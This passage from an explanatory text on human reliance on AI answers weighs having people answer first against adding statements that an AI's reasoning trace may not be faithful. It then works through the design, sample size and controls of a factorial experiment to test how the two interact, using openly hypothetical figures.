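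Answering first does not fully protect people, though. The hiring experiment and the comparison of graphs with text both made everyone answer first, and the AI still swayed some of them. Neither study can show how much worse people would have done without answering first.

The method also has drawbacks. It takes time on every question, including the many that the AI gets right. It does little to help someone who can't solve the problem, such as most of the high-school graduates who judged answers to entrance exam problems. People may also stick too firmly to their own first answer and reject more of the AI's right answers.

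Answering first, even when it works, corrects only how much people rely on the AI. A student who solves a problem, compares her answer with the AI's and rejects the AI's mistake may still be convinced that the trace showed exactly how the AI went wrong. A sentence about how faithful the trace is addresses that belief directly, so the two methods could complement each other.

### Why the question needs a factorial experiment

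None of these experiments compares people with and without a saliency map or trace, and also with and without a statement about its faithfulness. A factorial experiment would do this by combining the two in every possible way. In the simplest version, each participant belongs to one of four groups. These made-up results show how many wrong answers out of 100 each group accepts:

| | No statement | Statement |
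|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50 | 44 |
| Answer and trace | 60 | 48 |

An experimenter who tested only people with traces would find that the statement reduced the number from 60 to 48, and might conclude that it had corrected a 12-point effect of the trace. But the statement also reduced the number by 6 among people who saw no trace, so half of the benefit is general caution. The result of interest is the interaction, which is the difference between these two effects:

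interaction = (48 − 60) − (44 − 50) = −6

Comparing the trace's effect in the two columns gives the same figure. Without the statement, the trace leads people to accept 10 more wrong answers, but with the statement it leads them to accept only 4 more. If people with both the trace and the statement had accepted 54 wrong answers, the interaction would be zero. The statement would still have made people more careful, but the trace would have been as persuasive as it was without the statement.

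An interaction is hard to measure because it combines four averages, and each has its own sampling error. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of d standard deviations, with a two-sided significance level of 5%, the number of people in each group is

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 4 × 7.85 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For d = 0.2, this gives 4 × 7.85 ÷ 0.04 = 785 people per group.

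| Interaction (standard deviations) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 126 | 504 |
| 0.2 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 0.1 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

If a trace raised people's belief that they knew how the model had reached its answer by 0.4 standard deviations, a statement that halved this effect would produce an interaction of 0.2, which is not especially small. The five groups in the skin cancer study had about 84 people each. A factorial experiment with groups of that size could reliably detect only interactions of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could miss a useful effect of the statement.

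An experiment needs far fewer people if each participant judges some answers with a trace and others without one. Only the statement about what a trace can show then has to differ between participants, because people can't unread it. If a person's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes 786 people, in two groups of 393, instead of 3,140. However, reading several traces may change how people judge later answers without one.

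A statement about a trace also makes little sense to people who never see one. The answer-only group could instead read that the system sometimes explains its answers, and that these explanations may not show how it reached them. People who get no statement should read something else of the same length, such as a note about the system's supported languages, so that the amount of reading doesn't affect the comparison. Half of the answers should be wrong, so that people who just become more cautious don't seem to have better judgement. The experimenter should also ask separately whether the answer is right and whether the trace shows how the model reached it. Otherwise, people who misread the statement as a warning about the answer would seem to have understood it. Laypeople in Han and colleagues' study may have misread the faithfulness score in this way.
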